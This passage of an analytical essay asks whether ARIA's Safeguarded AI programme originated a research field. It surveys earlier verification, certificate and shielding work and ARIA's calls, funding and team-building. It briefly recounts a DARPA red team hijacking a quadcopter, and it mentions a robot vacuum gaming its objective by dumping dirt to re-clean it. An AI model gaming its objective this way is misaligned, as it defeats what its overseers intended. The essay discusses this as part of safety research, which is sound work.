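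Kohler's own evidence partly supports her. He writes that Weaver's policies deeply influenced several disciplines, "notably biochemistry", which already existed. A biochemist with a new ultracentrifuge could do better biochemistry without joining a new field. Kohler also says that his article is about Weaver's role as a manager, not the programme itself. The article is good evidence that Weaver planned and selected, but much weaker evidence that molecular biology came out of what he selected.

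The disagreement is partly about what "molecular biology" means. If it means using physical methods to study the molecules of living things, the foundation paid for a lot of it. If it means a community with its own questions, such as how genes carry information, then one has to show that the questions or the community came from Weaver's programme, which a list of grants can't do.

Weaver clearly expanded a kind of research and brought together techniques and people from separate sciences. The case that he originated a discipline is weaker. He first used his new name for the research to relabel his own grants, but the name may have helped form the area once scientists began using it themselves. Relabelling may therefore help create an area, so it matters whether people outside the programme adopt the name.

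### When the ARPA model suits a field

Most modern funders gave up allowing as much discretion as Weaver had, but DARPA (originally ARPA) kept something like it, and ARIA copied the idea. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (*Funding Breakthrough Research*, 2018) define the ARPA model by its flexible organisation and by programme directors' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think it suits "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system".

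An S-curve describes how a technology often improves. Progress is slow while researchers work out the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. A nascent curve is one near its start. An innovation system is inefficient if existing companies and funders leave promising technologies undeveloped. The model should therefore work best where a few people have a good idea and nobody will pay to develop it.

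On this account, a good programme director will usually find some earlier work, even in an area that is just starting, and will contribute by assembling and enlarging it. Earlier work on provably safe AI would weaken a claim that ARIA originated the area, but it wouldn't show that ARIA chose badly. Finding a mature field with plenty of money would be more damaging.

There is some evidence that such agencies bring people together. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies. However, DARPA may choose people who like to collaborate. There is little other evidence, and as far as Azoulay and colleagues know, only two academic researchers have ever had internal access to DARPA's archives. One great success can justify many failures,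 so counting papers and patents after a few years reveals little about whether a programme was worthwhile.

### Five tests

These studies suggest five tests for a funder that may have created a research area. None of them is decisive alone.

- Prior existence. Were people already working on the question before the first grant, and did they know about one another? If there were only isolated papers, the funder could still have assembled an area from them. If there was already a yearly workshop with its own name, it could only have enlarged one.
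- Change of personnel. Did people come in from other fields? Myers's results suggest that most applicants will come from nearby, so a large number of newcomers from distant fields would be strong evidence of influence.
- Change of topic. Did the funded researchers do different work afterwards, judging by their methods and results? A new vocabulary counts for little here. A real change also counts for less if the same researchers were already moving that way before they applied.
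- Parallel funding. Was anybody else paying for the same work? The search has to include grants under other names. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for instance, the NIH asked for a Zika vaccine in a broader call entitled "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens". Dates matter as well. A grant from before the programme's announcement suggests that the area could have grown without it, while a later one may exist because the programme persuaded another funder.
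- Survival without the funder. Do people carry on when the money stops? Ammann expects the most important applications to be ones that others build after the programme ends. Since the effects Myers measured took four to five years to fade, nobody can properly apply this test to Safeguarded AI before about 2030. An early sign would be researchers who win money elsewhere to continue the same work.

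## What work of this kind existed before ARIA's first grants?

When Dalrymple published his thesis in February 2024, researchers had been proving properties of computer systems for decades, often with public money. NASA's Langley Research Center had a research programme in formal methods for aerospace in 1995, according to the *Conference Report* of that year's COMPASS meeting on computer assurance. Work on using AI to find proofs and on producing certificates for learned controllers also had a substantial history. Parts of the common language for world models existed, but the integrated workflow had only been described in a series of proposals.

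### Verified software

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the part of an operating system that has to run with full control of the machine. In 2009 a team at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian laboratory, finished a proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the kernel at about 10,000 lines of code and the proof at about 480,000. It reports that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11 more, and improving the proof tools took another nine. The kernel is almost as fast as a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles rather than 206 to pass a standard message between programs.

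Xavier Leroy of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, did something similar for a compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. His compiler, CompCert, took three person-years. In 2011, John Regehr, who tests compilers by feeding them random programs, reported 325 bugs in various compilers. The ones in CompCert were all in a part that Leroy hadn't verified or in his model of the hardware. Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time looking for a case where the verified part produced wrong code, and found none.

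These two projects persuaded DARPA that HACMS had some chance of success. Before the first of the programme's three 18-month phases, a red team of professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common errors, and proved that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks, this time with all the source code, and couldn't break in.

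In the harder second phase, engineers put an unverified camera application on the same computer as verified software, with seL4 keeping them apart, and gave the red team full control of the camera's side. The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't affect the flight. Boeing's engineers arranged a helicopter's software the same way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the last phase, the researchers added a monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area even if its other software goes wrong. Dalrymple's plan for a monitor and a backup controller follows the same logic.

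Fisher led HACMS, so this is an insider's account, but the red team had good reason to look for faults. The tests were limited because the attackers never had physical access and everyone assumed the hardware worked. More importantly for ARIA, HACMS was about software that people had written, and people did most of the proving. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide, a shortage that makes it attractive to hand the proving to AI.

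### Proofs that machines find

Separating the search for a proof from the checking of it is an old idea. In his 1998 doctoral thesis, George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", a program that comes with a proof that it behaves well. The recipient checks the proof and doesn't have to trust the sender. Dalrymple cites a 2011 article by McConnell and colleagues for his general notion of a certificate. The article is about algorithms that return each answer with enough evidence for a simple program to check it.

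By 2020, neural networks had begun to do some of the searching for proofs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-f automatically proved 56.5% of theorems from MetaMath, a library of machine-checked mathematics. In 2022 a group at Meta reached 82.6% with a different system. Other groups were extending the method to Lean, a proof language whose users had built up more than 100,000 checked theorems by 2023. Companies much richer than ARIA were already paying for work on AI-found proofs. But these proofs were in pure mathematics, and an AI system that can find them may still be unable to prove anything about a physical system such as a power grid.

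### Certificates for controllers

The danger score in the repair crew example is a kind of function called a "barrier certificate". Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas introduced barrier certificates in conference papers in 2004, and Dalrymple cites their 2007 journal article. If a system has no randomness and its dynamics can never raise the score from its low starting value to the unsafe level, a barrier certificate can guarantee that the system will never become unsafe. For a partly random system, it limits the probability of danger, as it did for the repair crews. Dalrymple wanted this kind of guarantee, and the method was about 20 years old when the programme began.

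Control engineers had long used a related tool, the Lyapunov function, to prove that a system settles down. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, so its energy is a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated machine is hard. Researchers were trying neural networks for this by 2005, as the references in Abate, Ahmed and colleagues' *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) show.

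A neural network that behaves well at a million sampled points proves nothing about the points in between. Abate and colleagues therefore paired the network with a solver, a program that reasons about every state in a region at once. The work goes round in a loop:

1. The network learns a candidate function from sampled states.
2. The solver looks for any state in the region where the candidate breaks the rules, for example by failing to fall.
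3. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and the network learns again.
4. If the solver shows that there is none, the candidate is a proved Lyapunov function.

In 2021 they released a software tool, FOSSIL, that does this for Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. Dalrymple's plan to train controllers on the verifier's counterexamples uses the same loop.

The closest match to his aims came from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) studied controllers that must reach a goal while avoiding danger. The user chooses a probability, and the method tries to prove that the controller succeeds at least that often, with no time limit. A second neural network serves as the certificate, a kind of supermartingale that they introduced. The method can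 check an existing controller, improve one that fails the check or train a new one from scratch. They presented it as the first to give such guarantees for a broad class of systems with random disturbances.

They tested it on three tasks, all far simpler than balancing an electricity grid. In December 2023, some of the same researchers addressed longer tasks in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* by splitting a task into smaller ones and combining the guarantees. Dalrymple cited both papers in his thesis and called the second promising.

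By then this was a busy specialism, with enough papers for Charles Dawson, Sicun Gao and Chuchu Fan to publish a survey of learned certificates for robotics in 2023. Several countries funded the work. Canada's science research council supported *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023), whose reference list includes a dozen or so earlier works on the subject. In Britain, a doctoral centre funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council supported Alec Edwards, one of the researchers behind FOSSIL, according to the acknowledgements in *Neural Abstractions* (2023). The British state was therefore funding research on neural certificates before it did so through ARIA.

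### Shields and proofs about neural networks

Another approach is to leave the learned controller unproved and put something provable around it. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and some of the errors may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a "shield" that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

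A shield has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake while it still has room to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. They work out every state from which the environment could force an accident, whatever the controller does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to one of those states. This doesn't require inspecting the inside of the learner, which may be a neural network of any size.

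They tested shields on two small grids, a simulated car, a water tank and an Atari submarine game. The car had to learn to drive round a block. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster than without one, when it was still hitting walls at the end of training. Computing the car's shield took two seconds. In the submarine game, the shield made the player surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering its score.

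The shield needs a model of when each action is unsafe. The researchers had an exact model for the grid experiments because they had designed the grids. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method and argue that no method can avoid it. Their guarantee was also absolute, which suits a grid with walls better than a world with many small risks. Nils Jansen and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with shields that limit the probability of harm, and Dalrymple later considered using such shields in training.

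*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites versions of shielding for teams of learners and for learners with only partial information about their surroundings. The US Air Force and Army, DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund and a German university scheme funded the original shielding paper. Research on shields and neural certificates has continued, and recent examples include *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026).

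Other researchers tried to prove things about neural networks directly. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had about 300 artificial neurons, which made it tiny compared with a modern chatbot. From 2020, the makers of such tools compared them in a yearly competition. The tools often prove robustness, for example that small changes to a picture never change the label a network gives it. In October 2023, Desmartin and colleagues published work towards a formally verified checker for the proofs these tools produce. The last steps of Dalrymple's workflow use the same arrangement, in which a tool produces a proof and a checker verifies it.

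Dalrymple pointed out that robustness concerns only a network's inputs and outputs. A proof of robustness can show that a network in a car labels a blurred stop sign correctly, but it can't show that the car stops. Proving that also requires a model of the car and the road.

### Two American programmes

American public funders had also begun to support research specifically on combining machine learning with formal assurance. In 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on continually assuring the safety of vehicles and other machines with learned components. It extended HACMS's work on high-assurance vehicles to learned components, which HACMS had not covered.

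The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in 2023 with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that it ran with Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety research. The NSF asked for systems that researchers could show with high confidence to be safe. The programme's budget was about a quarter of Safeguarded AI's at the exchange rates of the time. A researcher with an idea for certifying a learned controller could therefore apply to a funder other than ARIA, although neither this programme nor the one before it set out to build a gatekeeper.

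### A language for models

The common language for world models has a different background, in applied category theory. This field provides a way to write rules for what it means to connect two models, such as one of an epidemic and one of a power grid. The Topos Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, was a centre for this work. Researchers there and elsewhere had built software for assembling epidemic models from smaller ones.

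Dalrymple started from this work, including a data format that Evan Patterson, Owen Lynch and James Fairbanks had published in 2022 and David Jaz Myers's draft textbook on the category theory of systems. But his list of questions for a December 2023 workshop shows how much was missing. He wanted one language to cover more than a dozen kinds of model, including differential equations, games and large language models. He was still asking what the natural mathematical form would be for systems that mix gradual change, sudden jumps and chance, as a power grid does.

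Dalrymple's list also includes a structure that combines ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, which Matteo Mio and colleagues, who study the mathematics of computer programs, described in 2020. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel arrived at much the same structure in 2021. According to Dalrymple, they did so independently and entirely because of AI safety. He asked whether somebody could unify the two. This overlap suggests that separate groups were already doing related work that a funder could bring together.

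### Proposals for dangerous AI

Most of the people who did this work were thinking about aircraft, robots and compilers, but a smaller group argued that the same methods could protect people from very capable AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) drew on a 2015 conference and was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It cited seL4 and HACMS as evidence that verification had advanced, and suggested both building AI systems on verified software and verifying the designs of the AI systems themselves.

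They also stated the approach's main weakness, that a proof protects nobody if its assumptions are false or its requirements are badly chosen. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. The approach's supporters were therefore familiar from the start with the objection Dickson raised in 2024.

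Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to a plan. They began with the standard procedure in formal methods, which already combined a model of the environment, a specification and a verifier that returns certificates or counterexamples. They then asked what goes wrong when the system is an AI. An engineer modelling rush-hour traffic, for example, may not be able to list everything that matters. If she makes the model very cautious, it will include so many impossible situations that the verifier reports a large number of false alarms.

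They suggested several remedies. An engineer who can't define "pedestrian" for a camera can still require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. The car can monitor the assumptions behind its proof while it drives, and a simple verified backup can take over from a complicated controller. They also wanted engineers to learn models of human drivers from data, and verifiers that return numbers as well as yes-or-no answers. NSF grants and a research centre partly sponsored by DARPA supported the work.

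This paper, published eight years before the thesis, contains most of the gatekeeper's technical structure. It doesn't include the use of powerful AI to write the models and find the proofs, or a process for the public to decide how much risk to accept. Seshia and colleagues were also less hopeful, and thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to build AI systems that are correct by construction in many settings, including autonomous driving.

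In December 2022, Dalrymple supplied the missing pieces in a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture, which he published on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI do what people intend. Under this proposal, AI systems would help people build a formal model of the world, people would negotiate over what they wanted from it, and developers would train a system and verify it against the model before using it. ARIA's grants can't have originated this integrated workflow, because Dalrymple had proposed it before the agency appointed him.

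Tegmark and Omohundro published a similar case in September 2023, and traced their thinking to a 2013 paper by Omohundro and a 2018 talk by Tegmark. They argued that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false statement, and that checking a proof takes little computation. They described how provable systems would stop every stage of an attack imagined by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, in which terrorists use an AI to design a deadly virus. The design software would not work without a proof that the product was harmless to people, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the computer chips would not run an uncertified AI in the first place.

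They disagreed with Dalrymple about what to deploy. He wanted to train neural networks that are easy to prove things about. They expected that networks would mostly remain too messy for that, and proposed using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. They suggested starting with easier targets, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and ARIA also put cybersecurity first in 2026.

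Not everyone thought such plans were possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who strongly doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would keep its original goal, except for a hypothetical AI that needed an impossible amount of computing power.

### Was the work neglected?

Dalrymple justified the programme by claiming that "very little R&D effort" was going into quantitative safety guarantees "about the deployment", even compared with AI safety as a whole. The words "about the deployment" exclude proofs of robustness, for instance, which are about the network alone. ARIA omits those words on its programme page, and in November 2024 it repeated that very little had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety. This broader claim is true only if one ignores research on proofs about networks, which has its own yearly competition.

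Even the narrow claim depends on what counts as AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro cite estimates that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research in 2023, and that only about one AI researcher in a thousand worked on it. If these are roughly right, guarantees could have received only part of a small total. But the estimates probably left out control engineers who published on barrier certificates, because they would have described their subject as control theory. The people who worried about dangerous AI may have neglected such guarantees while other fields were making steady progress on them.

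The claim therefore holds for some parts of the gatekeeper much better than for others.

Research on AI-found proofs already had funding before ARIA's first grants. Governments had paid for verified software and proof languages, and OpenAI and Meta had paid for AI to search for proofs. Hardly any of this money went into limits on the probability of physical harm, so a programme could still have added something, but it would have been directing well-funded research towards a new use.

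Dalrymple's claim doesn't hold for certificates for learned controllers either, even with his qualification. A reach-avoid certificate puts an upper bound on the probability that a controller fails in a modelled environment, which is what he meant by a guarantee about the deployment. The best evidence against the claim is his own bibliography, which cites Prajna and colleagues, Žikelić and colleagues, the 2023 survey and a newer version of FOSSIL. He could fairly have argued for enlarging an existing field, because the examples were small and nobody was spending enough to make them large.

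The claim is much stronger for the common language. Category theorists had good tools for joining models, but few were trying to prove limits on what an AI system might do. The two groups that found the same mathematics of uncertainty had apparently worked independently.

The case for novelty is strongest for the integrated workflow. Seshia and colleagues had written a research agenda, Dalrymple had written a forum post, and Tegmark and Omohundro had written what they called a manifesto. None of these came with a working system that went from a public discussion of risk to a proved controller. One reason, as Dalrymple argued, was probably that informed people thought the full version impossible or impractical. Goertzel's doubts and the caution of Seshia and colleagues both suggest this.

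The specialists did know something of one another's work. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote in 2017 that reinforcement learning and formal methods had "mostly isolated views" of safety. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, a 2020 paper on shields, cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper by researchers concerned about accidents with advanced AI. Seshia and colleagues had cited it too. The NSF's programme then gave people from both groups a reason to apply for the same funding, a year before ARIA did.

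## How did ARIA turn a proposal into a funded research community?

Dalrymple published his forum post on the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022, and ARIA's first grant decisions were due in July 2024. Over those 19 months, ARIA hired him, other specialists helped him turn the proposal into research questions, and he and 16 co-authors named the research area.

### From a hire to a call for proposals

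On its programme page, ARIA credits Dalrymple with five years of work on how mathematics could make AI reliable. Safeguarded AI was ARIA's second programme, according to the agency's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so he had few precedents to follow.

He began with an "opportunity space", ARIA's term for a broad area in which a director looks for a programme. He called his *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*. ARIA later shortened the title to "Mathematics for Safe AI", and now lists Safeguarded AI on its programme page under a space called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

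Dalrymple held the programme's first workshop in December 2023, two months before he published his thesis. An appendix to the thesis separates the five groups of questions prepared beforehand from seven that the participants wrote. The participants' questions corrected his plan as well as adding to it. One question was whether proofs that each part of a system is safe could be combined into a proof for the whole. In the mathematics of uncertainty that Dalrymple favoured, the answer can depend on the order in which a program deals with two unrelated uncertainties, and the participants asked whether a different version could avoid this fault.

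Dalrymple invited researchers to apply with these questions or related ones of their own. ARIA's theory call, which opened on 11 April 2024, also listed 11 mathematical themes it would welcome. At least six of them, including string diagrams and extended Petri nets, were already in the questions he had prepared. But one theme, "fibrations", appears only in a question from the participants, who wanted to use this construction to define systems and their specifications together. So the workshop shaped what ARIA asked for, although most of the themes were Dalrymple's.

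Dalrymple also knew a good deal about who might reply. Of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list, nine have a leader whose earlier work he had cited in the thesis. This suggests that ARIA drew much of its research community from people whose work he already knew, though such overlap is to be expected in a small field. ARIA requires directors and reviewers to withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest.

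The public could comment on the thesis after February 2024, and Dalrymple revised it twice. He moved the applications work forward and took the sociotechnical work out of the machine-learning strand. In the later revision, he explained that the sociotechnical work suited several academic groups publishing openly, whereas he planned to give the machine-learning money to a single organisation. He also added plans for joint workshops and working groups with researchers abroad. These changes affected the order and organisation of the work much more than the gatekeeper idea.

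### Seventeen authors and a name

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in May 2024, the month theory applications were due. Dalrymple and colleagues defined "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of approaches and named seven earlier research agendas as central examples. These included Dalrymple's own thesis, Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, and a later version of Seshia's programme for verified AI.

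Each of the seven agendas had at least one author who signed the paper, so the name was a label that several groups agreed to share for work they had already proposed. This relabelling may still have helped to assemble the area, because a control engineer who searched for the new name would find all seven agendas together.

Of the 17 authors, only Dalrymple gave ARIA as his affiliation. Nine worked at American universities. At least three others had ties to the programme then or acquired them later:

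- Nora Ammann gave her affiliation as PIBBSS, a research initiative on AI risk that she had co-founded, ARIA notes. She was already helping to run Safeguarded AI at the time.
- Alessandro Abate, of the University of Oxford, later led one of the theory projects.
- Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, became the programme's scientific director in August 2024.

The other 13 authors had no obvious connection with ARIA, and all 17 signed before the agency had awarded a grant. The name is therefore better evidence of a research area than "molecular biology" was when Weaver first applied it to his own grants, although the authors were also naming their own work.

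Bengio was the programme's most famous recruit. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. ARIA announced his appointment on 7 August 2024, the day it opened the applications call. He would advise the whole programme on science and strategy, focusing particularly on applications and machine learning, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024).

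Bengio already had a research agenda, called Cautious Scientist AI, for obtaining strong assurance that an AI system won't take harmful actions. ARIA described it as closely aligned with the programme. His appointment is another case of ARIA bringing in someone with an existing idea, and it probably drew attention from machine-learning researchers who would not have read a call about fibrations. But ARIA later cancelled or redirected the two strands he was to concentrate on.

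### The calls and the money

ARIA started with theory because most of the thesis depended on whether the mathematics could make progress. It planned to open the applications call in May 2024, but this slipped to August. Leaving aside machine learning and cybersecurity, the calls were:

| Strand | Date of call | Money on offer | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 22 listed; 10–16 expected |
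| Applications, phase 1 | 7 August 2024 | – | 9 |
| Sociotechnical | 15 October 2024 | – | 6 |
| Infrastructure and interaction | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 expected |

ARIA's lists of sociotechnical teams and theory projects don't include the sums awarded. For theory, the £3.5 million was a maximum that ARIA set before choosing recipients, and it told applicants that this included value added tax (VAT) where it applied. The official tender notice gives the value as £2.9 million before tax, which is £3.48 million with VAT at 20%.

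If ARIA kept to its spending ceiling, the 22 projects would have received an average of about £160,000, or £132,000 before tax. With the 10 to 16 awards it expected, the average would have been between £220,000 and £350,000. ARIA must therefore have given smaller grants or spent more than it planned, or added some of the 22 teams later. It did intend to invite new applicants for a second year of theory.

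At a British university, a grant of £160,000 might pay for one postdoctoral researcher for a year, with overheads, plus a small part of a professor's time and some travel. ARIA was also willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, but a grant of this size would then leave little for anybody else. Myers's estimate for a 30% change of topic in biomedicine was roughly 20 times as much. Even if mathematicians are cheaper to move, one year's salary for a junior colleague is a weak reason to leave a field, though a much better reason to spend a year on a neighbouring problem.

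The second year's budget, from September 2025, was smaller still, at an estimated £1.9 million. If all 22 teams had continued, they would have had about £86,000 each. The two years of theory come to £5.4 million, about 9% of the programme's £59 million, most of which ARIA had always intended for other work.

The infrastructure and interaction awards were much larger. Split among three to six teams, £14.2 million averages £2.4 million to £4.7 million per team over 27 to 30 months. Even per year, this is at least six times the average theory grant. ARIA wanted software companies and similar organisations that could hire staff and write professional code. It expected some successful applicants to recruit many of the people they needed after winning the award, so these grants could create jobs in the area as well as pay for people already in it.

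### What applicants had to promise

Theory applicants had less than seven weeks to submit a full proposal, and ARIA planned to decide six weeks later. Expert reviewers gave independent views, but the final choice depended on how the projects fitted together as a portfolio. ARIA could reject a strong proposal if another team was already doing something similar.

ARIA asked each applicant to define a problem precisely enough for a computer to check the answer, at least in principle. When asked what this meant, the agency told applicants to state the theorems they hoped to prove, as if these were the main results of a paper. Applicants could change the problem later if it proved too hard or was the wrong one, but they had to discuss the change with the programme director and probably with other teams.

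Applicants also had to explain how the project differed from the research they would normally do without ARIA. This was a direct question about additionality, and ARIA said it wanted work that had mostly not been done already. The answers are of limited use as evidence because every applicant knew which answer would help to win the grant. A category theorist could truthfully say that she wouldn't otherwise have written about AI safety, even if she would have proved much the same theorem about something else. Still, the answers gave ARIA a written record of what each team said it would have done, which the agency could compare with the team's later publications.

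### Making separate teams into a community

In the theory call, ARIA made "nucleating a research community beyond the programme" an objective alongside the technical ones. ARIA thought part of the problem was that people who model different systems don't know one another's mathematics. It didn't expect any applicant to understand every concept in the call.

ARIA discouraged proposals from several institutions unless the groups would work together about once a week. It preferred to choose small teams and connect them itself, which it did in four ways.

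#### Quarterly workshops

Theory teams had to meet every three months and spend a substantial part of each meeting on how their work could fit together. A team might change its definitions so that another could use its results, or two teams might find they were solving the same problem in different ways. ARIA later planned roughly quarterly events for teams from all the strands. It also holds optional events for grantees across the whole agency.

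#### Open publication

Grantees in the theory, infrastructure and interaction strands must let anyone who gives credit reuse their papers. They must also release their software under two permissive licences, let users choose between them, and promise not to use any patents aggressively. ARIA set these terms so that ideas would move quickly between teams. It also reasoned that rival countries or companies might one day use these tools to check each other's AI systems, and would be unlikely to trust a checker whose workings one of them owned.

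#### One language

The theory teams were to write one document together, a definition of the common language about as long as a doctoral dissertation. ARIA compared the language it hoped for to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most of today's databases. It planned to choose one grantee as lead author and assumed that a good candidate would emerge during the first year.

The language has to join models in several ways. For example, an electricity network might switch between normal operation and storm operation, with different repair rates in each. Models of two neighbouring networks would need to use the same figure for the power passing between them. A weather model might supply the breakdown rate for both. The language should also describe the internal workings of a neural network with 100 million parameters.

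A shared document like this makes it hard for researchers to avoid dealing with their disagreements. Two mathematicians with incompatible definitions can each give a talk at an ordinary conference without resolving the difference. If they have to use one language in the same document, somebody has to reconcile the definitions or leave one out. That process could turn 22 projects into a community, but it could also favour whichever approach the lead author knows best.

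ARIA's timetable made the task harder. The infrastructure teams were to start work on software for the language in June 2025, but the theory teams had until September 2026 to define the language. ARIA would decide whether each infrastructure team should continue after 12 months, about three months before the definition was due. The agency partly allowed for this by giving the infrastructure teams the first year to work out with the theorists what the software had to do.

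#### A survey of colleagues

ARIA planned to confidentially survey grantees about one another twice a year. It wanted to know whether each team's results were useful to other teams, whether the team used other teams' results, how its colleagues rated it as a collaborator, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work.

The survey was meant to approximate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each team contributes to a joint result. If the teams joined one at a time, each would add some amount to the value of the result. A team's Shapley value is the average amount it would add over every possible order of joining.

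Suppose the language needs a theory of uncertainty and a method for connecting models. Team A has the only theory of uncertainty, while B and C each have a method that would work. The language is worth nothing until A and at least one of the others have joined. The three teams can join in six possible orders. A completes the language in four of them, and B and C complete it in one each. So A gets two-thirds of the credit and the others get a sixth each. If C had never applied, A and B would get half each.

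The measure therefore rewards work that others need and can't get elsewhere. A survey can estimate this only roughly, since no one can rerun the programme without a given team. The measure may also reward people for being well liked, or for producing something useful within six months, when important theorems can take decades to become useful. It gives grantees a reason to cite each other's papers whether or not they needed them, so the question about excitement outside the programme is probably the most informative.

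ARIA applied the same idea when assessing projects in the infrastructure and interaction strands. It judges interaction teams by reviews from users across the programme. It judges infrastructure teams by how well they meet the theorists' requirements, so a company that built excellent software without talking to the theorists would fail.

### Did the teams build on one another?

Most of the public evidence comes from ARIA, and it is thin. ARIA writes that in convening the theory teams it brought together expertise in dynamical systems, imprecise probability, category theory and several other subjects, but people chosen for their varied expertise may still work separately. When Ammann became director, ARIA mentioned her established relationships with the grantees and reported that work on the tools was continuing as planned. Good relations with a funder don't show that the teams have used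 one another's results.

The project lists contain some hints of a connected programme. Mirco Giacobbe, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, leads a theory project on certificates and is also on a sociotechnical team studying how to verify an AI system's safety while preserving privacy. At least one person therefore works on both the mathematics and the governance. A theory project at the University of Edinburgh is called "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", which sounds like an attempt at the shared foundation. But these titles describe planned work, so they are evidence only of what ARIA wanted the teams to do.

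The language definition would be much stronger evidence, especially if it combined ideas from teams that had never worked together. After the May 2026 reorganisation, ARIA still described the definition on its theory page as the "intended output". By then, the theory teams were in the last months of their second year.

ARIA may have better evidence than it has published. If it ran the surveys as planned, it should know how many teams used each other's results and whether that number rose over time. It could release the totals without naming anyone. Outsiders can look for joint papers by teams that had not collaborated before, and look for people without ARIA funding who use the programme's open software.

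## Which researchers did the programme fund, and from which fields?

ARIA's 22 theory projects have 25 leaders, because three projects have two each. Most of the leaders are mathematicians and computer scientists who work on category theory, probabilistic programs, or verification. Only one is clearly an AI safety researcher.

ARIA lists the titles and leaders of these projects but does not describe them, so the groups below are based on the titles and on some leaders' earlier publications.

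| Home field | Projects | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 9 | Bonchi; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Hadzihasanovic; Master and Mihejevs; David Jaz Myers; Sobocinski; Zanasi |
| Verification of random and neural systems | 5 | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Gogioso; Komendantskaya and Atkey |
| Probabilistic programming and logic | 4 | Kammar; Rajani and Orchard; Silva; Staton |
| Concurrency (systems in which many things happen at once) | 2 | Kavvos; Yoshida |
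| AI safety | 1 | Kosoy |
| Complex systems | 1 | Rosas |

A few project leaders could go in another row. Alexandra Silva's project is about randomised distributed systems, which would also fit under concurrency, and Stefano Gogioso and Alex Kavvos are classified only by their projects' titles. Category theory would be the largest group wherever these leaders were placed.

This mix is close to what ARIA had planned. In March 2024, five weeks before the theory call opened, ARIA held a two-day meeting in Birmingham to look for promising research problems. Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Programme Discussion Report* that ARIA chose the guests to be the "nucleation cluster for a new R&D community". The group was to be centred in applied category theory, with links to formal verification, AI safety and machine learning. Verification was well represented among the funded projects, with five, but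 only one project came from AI safety, and none appears to have a leader whose main field is machine learning.

### What the theory teams proposed

Several of the category theorists work with string diagrams, which are drawings where boxes stand for processes and the wires joining them stand for whatever passes from one process to the next. For the repair crews, a box for the weather might feed a box for breakdowns, which feeds a box for the backlog. Fabio Zanasi of University College London (UCL) proposed rules for redrawing such diagrams when the boxes involve chance. With a complete set of rules, anyone could prove that two models describe the same random process by redrawing one until it matched the other. Pawel Sobocinski of Tallinn University of Technology proposed a logic made of string diagrams, so that engineers could draw a specification in the same style as the model.

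Amar Hadzihasanovic, also in Tallinn, proposed a language for Petri nets. A Petri net has tokens, such as waiting jobs and free crews, and events that use tokens up or produce them. Starting a repair uses up one waiting job and one free crew, and finishing it frees the crew.

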